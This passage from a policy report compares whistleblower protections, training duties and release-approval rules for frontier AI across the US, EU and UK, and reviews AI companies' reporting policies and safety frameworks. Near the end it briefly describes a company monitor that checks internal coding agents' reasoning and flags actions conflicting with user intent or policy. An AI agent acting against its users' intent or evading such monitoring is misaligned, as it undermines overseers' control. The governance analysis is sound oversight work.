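The bill also would not stop a developer from retaliating against outside evaluators who have access to its models. It defines an employer as whoever pays the person for work, and these evaluators are paid by their evaluation firm. Their warnings to the developer's own safety team might not count as internal reports, because the bill protects internal reports only within the reporter's own employer. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

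Congress has closed a similar gap before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at listed companies, but officials dismissed many early complaints because the complainants worked for subsidiaries. Congress later extended the act to subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court held that it also covers contractors' employees. The coverage of people who aren't direct employees may soon affect more people in AI. In September 2026 California created systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

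The bill also leaves out breaches of state law, although states have written most of the AI-specific rules. A researcher who reported a developer for breaking its SB 53 framework would have to rely on California law alone. Congress might weaken that protection too. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups supported the federal bill but opposed any deal that gave up state powers over AI in return for it. They argued that without state rules, the problems staff reported would no longer violate any law.

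Back pay may not include equity, which can be a large share of an engineer's pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. For an engineer who lost a year's work, double back pay would be about $1.1 million if it included equity, but only about $480,000 to $620,000 if it covered cash alone. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes equity, and one recent decision held that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues recommend naming equity in the bill.

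Staff on work visas who are dismissed can also lose the right to stay in the country. California already forbids employers to retaliate by threatening to contact immigration authorities, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*. That rule does not help an engineer whose visa depends on the job. Under the proposed amendment, a whistleblower who made a credible case could receive work authorisation and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. The whistleblower would not have to win first, since a legal case can easily outlast a visa.

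AIWI's publications differ on whether the law should protect whistleblowers who go public. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide AIWI published the same month, Ganz and Koch (2026) advise against such protection in the United States because it has no precedent there.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

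The European Union has dealt with lawful dangers mainly by making more of them unlawful. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so releasing a model without dealing with a known danger may well breach the act. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the act has applied the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act. Before then, the directive protected a report about AI only if the report also concerned a subject it already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

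The directive covers far more people than the American laws. It protects employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, job applicants and people who work under a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation, and businesses that the reporter owns or works for. To be protected, reporters need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach. Breaches include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules.

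Under the EU's whistleblower directive, if someone shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, so penalties and compensation vary, but nobody can sign the rights away.

The EU AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language. The tool encrypts the report and gives the reporter a secure inbox where the office can ask questions and send updates. This makes it harder for an employer to identify the reporter, and the directive still protects an anonymous reporter whom the employer later identifies. For the tool's first eight months, however, the directive might not have protected someone whose report concerned only the AI Act.

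The United Kingdom relies on general employment law, chiefly the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. A worker may report a danger to anyone's health or safety even if no law has been broken, and tribunals can award compensation without an upper limit. "Worker" includes agency staff and some contractors, but not everyone who is self-employed. Agreements that try to prevent protected disclosures are void. Reports to a regulator on the government's official list face fewer conditions than reports to other outsiders, but each regulator has its own subject and the country has no general AI regulator, so a tester worried about a model's cyberattack capabilities may struggle to find one whose subject fits.

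### Objections to wider protection

Companies worry most about trade secrets. If the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could hire a competitor's employee and learn the competitor's methods by calling the disclosure whistleblowing. The federal bill reduces this risk by protecting only reports made to officials, Congress and people inside the company. Bullock and Arnold consider this a sensible balance.

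Whistleblowers who disclose trade secrets may have less protection than it appears. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected breach of law. The new bill protects "lawful" acts of disclosure and adds no immunity. An employer could therefore argue that disclosing trade secrets to report a danger that breaks no law was itself unlawful. Ganz and Koch recommend immunity for all protected disclosures, which would rule out that argument. Section 1102.5 also does not apply to employers' actions against staff who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets.

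A report can also be a security risk, for instance if it explains how to bypass a model's safeguards. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that lawmakers could protect only reports to a designated office able to handle such material securely. This would reassure companies and give staff an obvious place to go. But anyone who reported to the wrong agency would lose protection, so the rule would work only if staff knew about the office beforehand.

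Gandhi's concern about abuse applies most strongly to rewards, which none of these laws offers for an AI safety report. An employee might still file a false report to obstruct a deserved dismissal, but the contributing-factor test limits this abuse because an employer with good records can show that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The EU directive also requires member states to penalise people who knowingly make false reports.

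The Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Covering them would expose companies to more claims and require changes to many contracts. Greenberg Traurig already advises developers to consider checking their suppliers' contracts, because California defines employment broadly. The burden would not be unusual, though, because federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways all protect contractors, according to the newspaper's comparison. Bullock and Arnold add that a law against retaliation requires no licence or new safety procedure, so a company that does not retaliate has little else to do.

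### One evaluator under six regimes

Suppose the tester in the waterworks example is an outside evaluator. The developer describes the test results honestly and follows its published framework, which does not mention water systems, so the release breaks no American law. The evaluator reports the danger to a government agency, and the developer responds by ending the evaluator's work. For each regime, the table assumes that its law applies to the evaluator's contract.

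| Regime | Self-employed evaluator paid by the developer | Employee of an evaluation firm |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | No protection | No protection |
| California, SB 53 | No protection | No protection |
| New York, section 740 | Probably protected, if the evaluator tried to warn the developer first or an exception applied | Doubtful, because the law concerns the activities of the person's own employer |
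| Federal bill, if enacted | Protected, given a reasonable belief that the developer responded inadequately | Protected against the firm but not the developer |
| European Union | Protected, given reasonable grounds to believe that the release breached the AI Act | The same, and the protection extends to the firm |
| United Kingdom | Depends on whether the evaluator counts as a worker, and on the recipient | Protected mainly against the firm, depending on the recipient |

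California law would not protect the evaluator, because neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 clearly covers independent contractors and there is no breach to report. A staffing-agency worker might be able to treat the developer as an employer under section 1102.5, but would still have no breach to report. SB 53 would not protect even a member of the developer's own safety team, because a person directs the attack.

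The federal bill would bar the evaluation firm from dismissing its employee for the report, but the developer could still stop giving the firm access to its models. A small firm with two or three large clients might therefore discourage its staff from reporting anything that would upset one of them. The EU directive addresses this by protecting the firm as well and treating the early cancellation of a contract as retaliation.

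The result in California would be different if a large developer had published a materially false account of the tests, because the developer would have broken SB 53. The evaluation firm's employee could then report a breach of state law, and section 1102.5 would forbid the firm to retaliate. A self-employed evaluator who discovered the same false account would probably still have no protection.

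## What the law requires on training and prior approval

Whistleblower law can protect a tester who reports a danger, but it does not ensure that the recipient understands the report or that the company waits for an answer before releasing the model. Training duties and approval rules can ensure both, but existing ones mostly cover particular uses of AI, such as face recognition by police. Neither the European Union nor the United States requires frontier developers to get outside approval before releasing a model.

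### The duty to train staff

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act sets the broadest training duty. It applies to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their work. From 2 February 2025, both had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff and anyone else who operated AI systems for them. The act did not define a sufficient level.

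In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to lift this duty from companies as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to simplify the act. The Commission and the member states would instead have had to encourage companies to train their staff.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments kept companies' AI literacy duty but softened it. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of others who operate AI systems for them. Providers and deployers must still consider what those people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect, but do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

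A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an "obligation of means", which requires an effort but not a particular result. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says companies should document their training and awareness programmes but need not certify that each person is competent.

The stricter version never had much force. Under the Commission's guidance, national authorities were to start enforcing it in August 2026, but the softer wording came days earlier. The act's list of specific fines also omits Article 4, so any penalty depends on national law.

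The new regulation's preamble justifies the change mainly on the grounds that strict duties did not suit every kind of provider and deployer and added to the burden on smaller firms, though it gives no figures. The vagueness of the old duty is arguably the better reason. A dentist with an AI scheduling tool and a bank that scores borrowers with AI both had to reach a level that nobody had defined. Careless firms could therefore claim that any effort was sufficient, and others might pay, out of caution, for certificates the law did not require.

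The softer rule makes compliance easier to prove, but compliance is now weaker evidence that staff know enough. Under the old text, a regulator investigating a failure could have asked whether they did. Now the regulator can ask only whether the employer took suitable measures, and an attendance list does much to show that. Context still counts, so a bank would struggle to defend showing its loan overseers the same half-hour video as its receptionists. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), a note from a German platform for AI courses, welcomed the outcome because the duty survived at all. It takes experiments to tell whether such courses change what overseers do.

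Article 4 does not directly help regulators or the public. But Article 70 requires national authorities to have enough staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, so the act requires a level of competence from regulators that it no longer requires from companies.

### Competence and authority for overseers

The act sets stronger rules for the people who oversee high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include certain ones used in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and those that assess whether a person is creditworthy.

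Article 14 requires providers to design such a system so that an overseer can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

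Overseers need authority as much as training. If only a manager can overrule the system, and that manager dislikes delays, a loan overseer who spots contradictory payslips will soon stop reporting them. Article 26 would require the bank to give the overseer enough authority to act on what they see.

Neither article applies yet. According to Lewis Silkin, the Digital Omnibus moved the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble cites late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as reasons for the delay. Until December 2027, the softened Article 4 is the only part of the AI Act that requires a bank to train the staff who oversee its lending AI. A system already on the market by then will generally stay outside the high-risk rules unless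 its design changes significantly.

### Approval rules for police, soldiers and officials

Article 5 contains the AI Act's strictest approval rule. It bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, for example with cameras that compare the faces of passers-by to a watchlist. It makes exceptions for finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, for preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and for locating suspects in serious crimes. Even then, the member state must have passed a law allowing the practice, and a judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use. The approver must be satisfied, based on objective evidence, that the use is necessary and proportionate.

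In an urgent case, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. This rule has applied since February 2025, and the Digital Omnibus did not change it. Independent approval is a strength because a judge has no stake in the operation and is less likely to repeat the police's mistakes. However, the judge relies largely on evidence that the police have selected, and if police have already made an arrest in an urgent case, deleting the data does not undo it.

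Article 26 has a looser rule for searching recorded footage for a suspect. Police may ask for approval up to 48 hours after they begin. They need no approval when first identifying a potential suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the offence. This rule will take effect with the other high-risk duties in December 2027.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, its two-person rule, will forbid a deployer to act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Their errors will still be correlated to some extent, since both look at the same pair of images and know that the system has proposed a match. EU or national lawmakers can also set the rule aside for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the check disproportionate. This is a large gap, because a false match in those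 fields can lead to someone being detained.

In the United States, the strictest approval rule for AI applies to weapons. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires senior officials to review most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development begins. The weapon is reviewed again before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

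Two reviews make sense because officials can judge only a design and a test plan before development, while before fielding they can look at test results and at whether operators have adequate training. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles, where a person may be too slow to approve each shot. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews, but not the legal review, for urgent military need. The directive governs approval of a type of weapon and does not require a person to approve each attack. Because it is department policy rather than a statute, the department can change it without Congress.

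Civilian agencies follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, such as refusing a benefit. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the remaining risk. The agency must also train the system's operators.

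Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. These requirements come close to an authorisation rule, but the reviewer and the person who signs both work for the agency that wants to use the system. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive the requirements, for instance if they would seriously obstruct critical work, but must report any waiver to the budget office.

### Proposals for frontier models

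Rules for frontier models differ mainly in what happens if the government does nothing. The waterworks model, for example, is a week from release. If the developer needs a licence, it can't release the model until a public authority approves it. If the authority only has a power to block, the release goes ahead as scheduled unless the authority blocks it in time. An understaffed agency therefore delays safe models under a licensing law, but lets dangerous ones through if it only has a power to block.

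Unlike prior approval, other measures don't let officials stop a release. A right of access lets them test the model and warn the developer, and a publication rule lets the public read the developer's own account of the risks, perhaps only on the day of release.

| Measure | Kind of rule | Main term | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework | Approval | Licence from an independent body | Proposed in 2023, not enacted |
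| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Power to block | Government could stop an unsafe release | Talks had stalled by late September |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Compulsory testing | Developers must join a federal testing programme | Sent to committee in September 2025 |
| AI Safety Board bill | Access | 45 days before release | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act | Access | At least 21 days before release | Introduced, not enacted |
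| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary testing | Up to 30 days before release | Framework established |
| Massachusetts Senate provision | Outside evaluation | Every four months | In negotiation between the two chambers |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Publication and notice | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Enacted |
| White House accord | Voluntary audit | Internal controls and outside auditors | Signed on 29 September |

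Licensing had prominent supporters early on. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed licensing in a framework they published that September.

The two senators' later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let developers deploy a model only if they took part in a testing programme and supplied the information officials requested. A developer that did both could release a model that had tested badly, so the bill is weaker than the pre-market approval by the Energy Department that Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* reports fines of at least $1 million a day for developers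 that do not comply. The department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days, and that system could include licences.

In 2026, US senators discussed giving the government a stronger power. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

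Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. A single objection defeats a request for unanimous consent, the Senate's quickest way to pass a bill. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Cruz objected when Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, requested unanimous consent for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The proposal for an AI Safety Board was among the measures that failed in September. Its 45 days of access would have given officials time to find a danger such as the waterworks attack, but access alone does not let anyone refuse a release.

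Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models before release, but King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that developers would need no approval and would not have to fix anything the agency found. Under the existing executive order, companies choose whether to submit a model, and the testing concerns cybersecurity.

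Massachusetts could become the first state to require outside evaluation. The fullest proposal is an amendment offered in July, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). A large developer would publish a risk report and update it at least every 180 days. Outside evaluators would assess the risks independently, with access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted documents. They would have to state publicly whether they disagreed with the developer's conclusions. The developer could pay them, but could not make payment depend on the result. A separate firm would audit the developer's compliance with the law each year.

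The amendment does not require developers to wait for these evaluations or risk reports before releasing a model. A developer could launch a model the day after one evaluation and run it for almost four months before the next. The evaluators would put pressure on developers mainly through publicity. However, the risk reports would also cover unreleased models that the company uses internally if they are much more capable than its public ones.

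The Massachusetts Senate passed AI evaluation requirements in July as part of an economic development bill, but the House version has no AI provisions. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree. Anthropic supports the AI provisions, while OpenAI and Google oppose them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

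Existing state laws focus on disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A federal draft would similarly require developers to publish a report on each new model before or at deployment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Because developers could wait until deployment to publish, nobody outside the company would have to see the report in time to object.

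The EU also lets developers release models without prior approval. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the act's threshold for systemic risk, and must then assess and reduce the risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order works for a model on the company's own servers, but not for weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. China comes closer to licensing, since public chatbots there have in practice needed clearance from the internet regulator before launch. That review focuses heavily on political content.

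President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Lau and colleagues list its commitments as internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord as "police yourselves". According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president presented the accord as a sign that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

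An honest auditor may well find a problem that the company missed, but the accord is voluntary, and breaking it is not in itself illegal. So an employee in California who reported that a company had ignored its auditors would not be reporting a breach of law, and section 1102.5 would not protect them on that ground alone. Under the accord, companies' own approval rules remain the main check on a release.

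### Arguments over licensing

Supporters of licensing point out that some releases cannot be reversed. A fine or a recall order comes too late once the weights are public or somebody has used the model to build a weapon. Governments already require approval before a company sells a new drug or operates a nuclear reactor, for much the same reason.

Competition strengthens the argument for licensing. A company that delays a release to investigate a strange test result may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If every developer needs a licence, the rival has to satisfy the same authority. The approver's salary also does not depend on the launch date.

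Under licensing, the law would also protect more whistleblowers' reports. If developers had to disclose all relevant test results in a licence application, hiding the waterworks finding would break the law, and a tester could report that breach.

The main practical objection to prior approval is that regulators may not know what to look for. A drug regulator can ask for a trial that measures a defined outcome, but no comparable test can establish that a general-purpose model is safe. A model may also have abilities that nobody thought to test for. Most of the experts work for the companies seeking approval, so an agency might end up approving whatever those companies recommend.

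Under the approval inequality set out earlier, the case for licensing depends heavily on the regulator's skill. Suppose 2% of new frontier models are dangerous, the regulator wrongly holds back 10% of the safe ones at a cost of $1 billion each, and reviewing any model costs $50 million. If the regulator catches half of the dangerous models, licensing is worthwhile when a dangerous release would cost more than about $15 billion. If it catches only one in ten, the threshold rises to $74 billion. These numbers are illustrative, but a severe pandemic would cost far more than either threshold. Someone who thinks a model could start one can therefore favour licensing even by a mediocre agency, unless they think the share of dangerous models is far smaller, such as one in a million.

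Critics also fear that licences would protect the companies that already have them. A large developer can afford lawyers and wait through a year of paperwork, but a university group or a start-up may not be able to. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued in 2023 that burdensome licensing was a bad way to make AI safer and would suit large companies that want less competition from open-source models. Requiring licences only for the most expensive models would spare most small developers, but the threshold is hard to set. California's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations is easy to measure, yet a smaller model may be just as dangerous. A U.S. Senate bill (2026) instead covers models that perform, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk. That definition is more closely tied to the danger, but a developer may not know whether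 it applies until after training the model.

Opinion is also divided on foreign competition. American licensing rules do not bind developers in China, and if American companies wait while Chinese ones do not, the most capable models may come from developers outside the system. Warner argues in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the United States can strengthen its safety rules without losing the race. How far licensing would set American companies back depends largely on how long the review takes. A three-week review that runs alongside the company's own final tests might delay a launch very little, whereas an open-ended one could hold a model back until it was obsolete.

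## What AI companies' published policies say

No American or EU law requires outside approval for a release, so the rules most likely to hold one back are those the company wrote for itself. Companies also design much of their own reporting systems and choose who reads the anonymous reports that SB 53 requires large developers to accept. They record these choices in their whistleblowing policies and safety frameworks.

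### Who publishes a whistleblowing policy

In mid-2026, only two of nine leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had a public whistleblowing policy, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks.

Google, Meta and xAI have published only parts of their whistleblowing policies. Google's code of conduct lists channels for raising concerns, forbids retaliation and covers both employees and its extended workforce. Meta's code refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that outsiders cannot access. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had found much the same at both companies the previous November. xAI states that its employees are protected when they warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety. The index lists Microsoft, which it does not grade, among large companies that publish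 yearly whistleblowing statistics.

In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Its appeal, *AI Companies*, distinguishes three levels of openness. At Level 0 a company discloses little more than that a policy exists, at Level 1 it publishes the policy, and at Level 2 it publishes results, such as the number of reports and how many of the people who made them later left the company. Only OpenAI was then at Level 1, having published its policy in October 2024 after the dispute over its exit agreements.

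Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025, and OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one in January 2026. It is unclear how much AIWI's campaign contributed to these changes. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising its policy when AIWI's comments arrived. SB 53 took effect that January, and although it doesn't require companies to publish their policies, it gave both companies a reason to put their procedures in order. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company, which AIWI declined to name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

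None of the AI companies in the campaign has reached Level 2. Anthropic has come closest by promising to monitor and review how well its policy works. For comparison, AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of about 70 Dutch companies published whistleblowing statistics.

### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI (2026) applies its policy to employees, interns, contractors and "anyone else providing services" to the company. Contractors should report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it is an emergency or involves OpenAI employees. Anyone who wants to stay anonymous can use the Integrity Line, which lets the compliance team ask them questions without learning who they are.

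OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, harassment, intentional breaches of AI safety policy | Risks from new model abilities, weak safeguards, non-compliance with the safety framework |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with subject experts |
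| Formal investigation | Yes, if the allegation is credible and specific enough | No |
| Deadlines | Acknowledgement within 2 business days and an update within 30 days, in normal circumstances | None |
| Possible escalation | The board's Audit Committee | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

Most of what a safety tester would report falls in the right-hand column. The waterworks finding is a risk from a new ability, so OpenAI would not have promised the tester an answer before the release or by any other deadline. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists the new deadlines among the main improvements, but OpenAI set them only for reports of misconduct.

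The safety review is also narrow, because Compliance checks only whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If senior leaders had read the waterworks result and decided to release the model anyway, Compliance could close the review without asking whether they were right. OpenAI's reason is that safety concerns can be good-faith disagreements, and a compliance officer is poorly placed to settle an argument about what a model can do. But although the process can alert leaders to a danger they missed, it is much less able to stop them from accepting one they know about.

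Staff may go to a regulator, law enforcement or Congress without telling OpenAI first, and the policy links to the California Attorney General's hotline. Going to the press is riskier because OpenAI lists unauthorised media leaks as misconduct. OpenAI (2026) also said when announcing the new policy that confidentiality agreements still forbid staff to reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. An appendix for the EU recognises the directive's conditions for public disclosure.

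OpenAI had largely or partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, in AIWI's judgment. But AIWI found no appeal process, no separate procedure for reports about senior leaders and no commitment to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may do these things in practice. AIWI warns that a company policy usually gives employees no rights they can enforce in court. A tester dismissed by OpenAI would therefore have to rely on the statutes.

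### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's public whistleblowing policy is narrower and covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary safety framework. When Anthropic first published the whistleblowing policy, it handled other misconduct under unpublished policies.

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) found that the first version of the policy seemed to let research partners and evaluation organisations report, as well as employees and board members. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside provider, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the framework. Reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president.

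The Future of Life Institute gave the March 2026 version full marks for anonymous two-way contact and for protecting reports to regulators. It gave no marks for deadlines, appeals or a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

The policy's scope matters because Anthropic has two frameworks. On its transparency hub, Anthropic says that the RSP is voluntary and that it complies with SB 53 through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The hub lists cyber offence under the compliance framework but not among the RSP's thresholds, and describes the anonymous channel as a way to report possible RSP violations. A tester who found the waterworks ability might therefore have to raise it in Anthropic's general forum for safety concerns, or under a policy outsiders cannot read.

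Section 1102.5 would protect any employee who reported a breach of the compliance framework, but probably not one who reported a breach of the RSP alone. That employee would have to rely mainly on Anthropic's promise not to retaliate.

### How the Future of Life Institute scores the policies

In its November 2025 scores, the Future of Life Institute (2025) rates each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, most of them based on international standards and the EU directive. The items cover reporting channels, protection, investigations, oversight of the system and AI-specific provisions, and the overall score is the average across these five groups. The institute uses public documents and companies' survey answers, and gives zero where it has no information.

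| Company | Public policy in July 2026? | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for RSP breaches | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | No | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | No | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Google ranks second, although it has not published a full policy, because the institute gives credit for its survey answers. Meta's score more than doubled after it answered the survey, so the rise may reflect fuller disclosure rather than better protection. Meta also told the institute that it was developing a channel for reporting AI risks to its internal governance function, its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk.

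Survey answers are weaker evidence than published documents. In July 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it did not allow anonymous reports and that managers had to approve an investigation before it began. By November it said that staff could report anonymously and that investigations did not need managers' approval. xAI may have changed its policy in those four months, or it may have answered differently about the same policy.

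Small differences in the July index's scores mean little. The index gives OpenAI zero for secure two-way contact with anonymous reporters, although OpenAI's policy provides for it. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's overall score from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google's. The index also gives OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although AIWI could not find one in the policy.

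### Who approves a model

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The group can delay a release by asking for more evidence, but it cannot veto one. The index's reviewers object that leaders can override the group, and the institute recommends removing that power.

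Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Both were senior figures in the same company and relied on the same internal reports, so their errors were probably correlated, which would weaken the protection of requiring two people to decide. The officer also receives reports of RSP breaches, so a tester who thought a release broke the policy might be complaining to someone who had approved it.

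The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and provides for risk reports and external review. According to the company's transparency hub, the reports explain its decisions about whether to keep developing and deploying its models. Anthropic publishes them every three to six months and shares them with its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. A reviewer who reads a report after a model's release is too late to prevent the release, though they can still criticise the decision.

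Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision after receiving a written assessment and a recommendation. Because of this option to delegate, readers cannot tell from the framework alone how senior the approver will be.

Responsibility is harder to trace at the other three companies. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executives. Its reviewers found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment, and that xAI's defines no decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body. A tester at xAI could therefore show that a model had crossed a threshold without knowing whose approval the release needed.

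The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One argument for such conditions is that a careful company that pauses alone may lose the market to a careless one. But they loosen the rule when a rival launches, which is also when an approver faces the most pressure to say yes.

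### Approval for internal use

Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover internal deployment. OpenAI told the institute that outside evaluators finished testing its model only after staff had begun using it widely. OpenAI also described a monitoring system that checks the work of its internal coding agents, including their reasoning, and flags actions that may conflict with a user's intent or company policy. This system can catch an agent misbehaving only after the company has put the model to use.

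On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making AI models more capable. The wait could give people time to notice a flaw in a model before it starts work on its successor.

A waiting period is weaker than an authorisation rule if work can begin on the fifteenth day without anyone's approval. It still gives testers two weeks to find a problem and staff two weeks to report one. However, the institute found no deadline in Anthropic's whistleblowing policy for acknowledging a report, so a warning sent on the first day could still be unanswered when the wait ends. The waiting period also covers only one kind of internal use.

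Access to the models themselves is more tightly controlled. Anthropic's hub describes "two-party controls" on the company's models, with checks on each user's permission. These controls protect against a single insider stealing a model, but not against a bad decision to release one.

### What companies promise on training

Companies publish much less about training than about reporting or approval. The institute looked for regular training on the whistleblowing system, with special courses for managers and investigators. Meta received full marks and the other eight companies received zero, though the zeros may mean only that those companies disclosed nothing.

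OpenAI expects its managers to listen to concerns, take them seriously and pass them on promptly, but its policy does not mention training them to do so. AIWI also found no commitment to the yearly notice of employees' rights that SB 53 requires. The EU's code of practice lists telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year as one example of a healthy risk culture. However, a yearly notice explains where to report without helping staff judge which test results to report.

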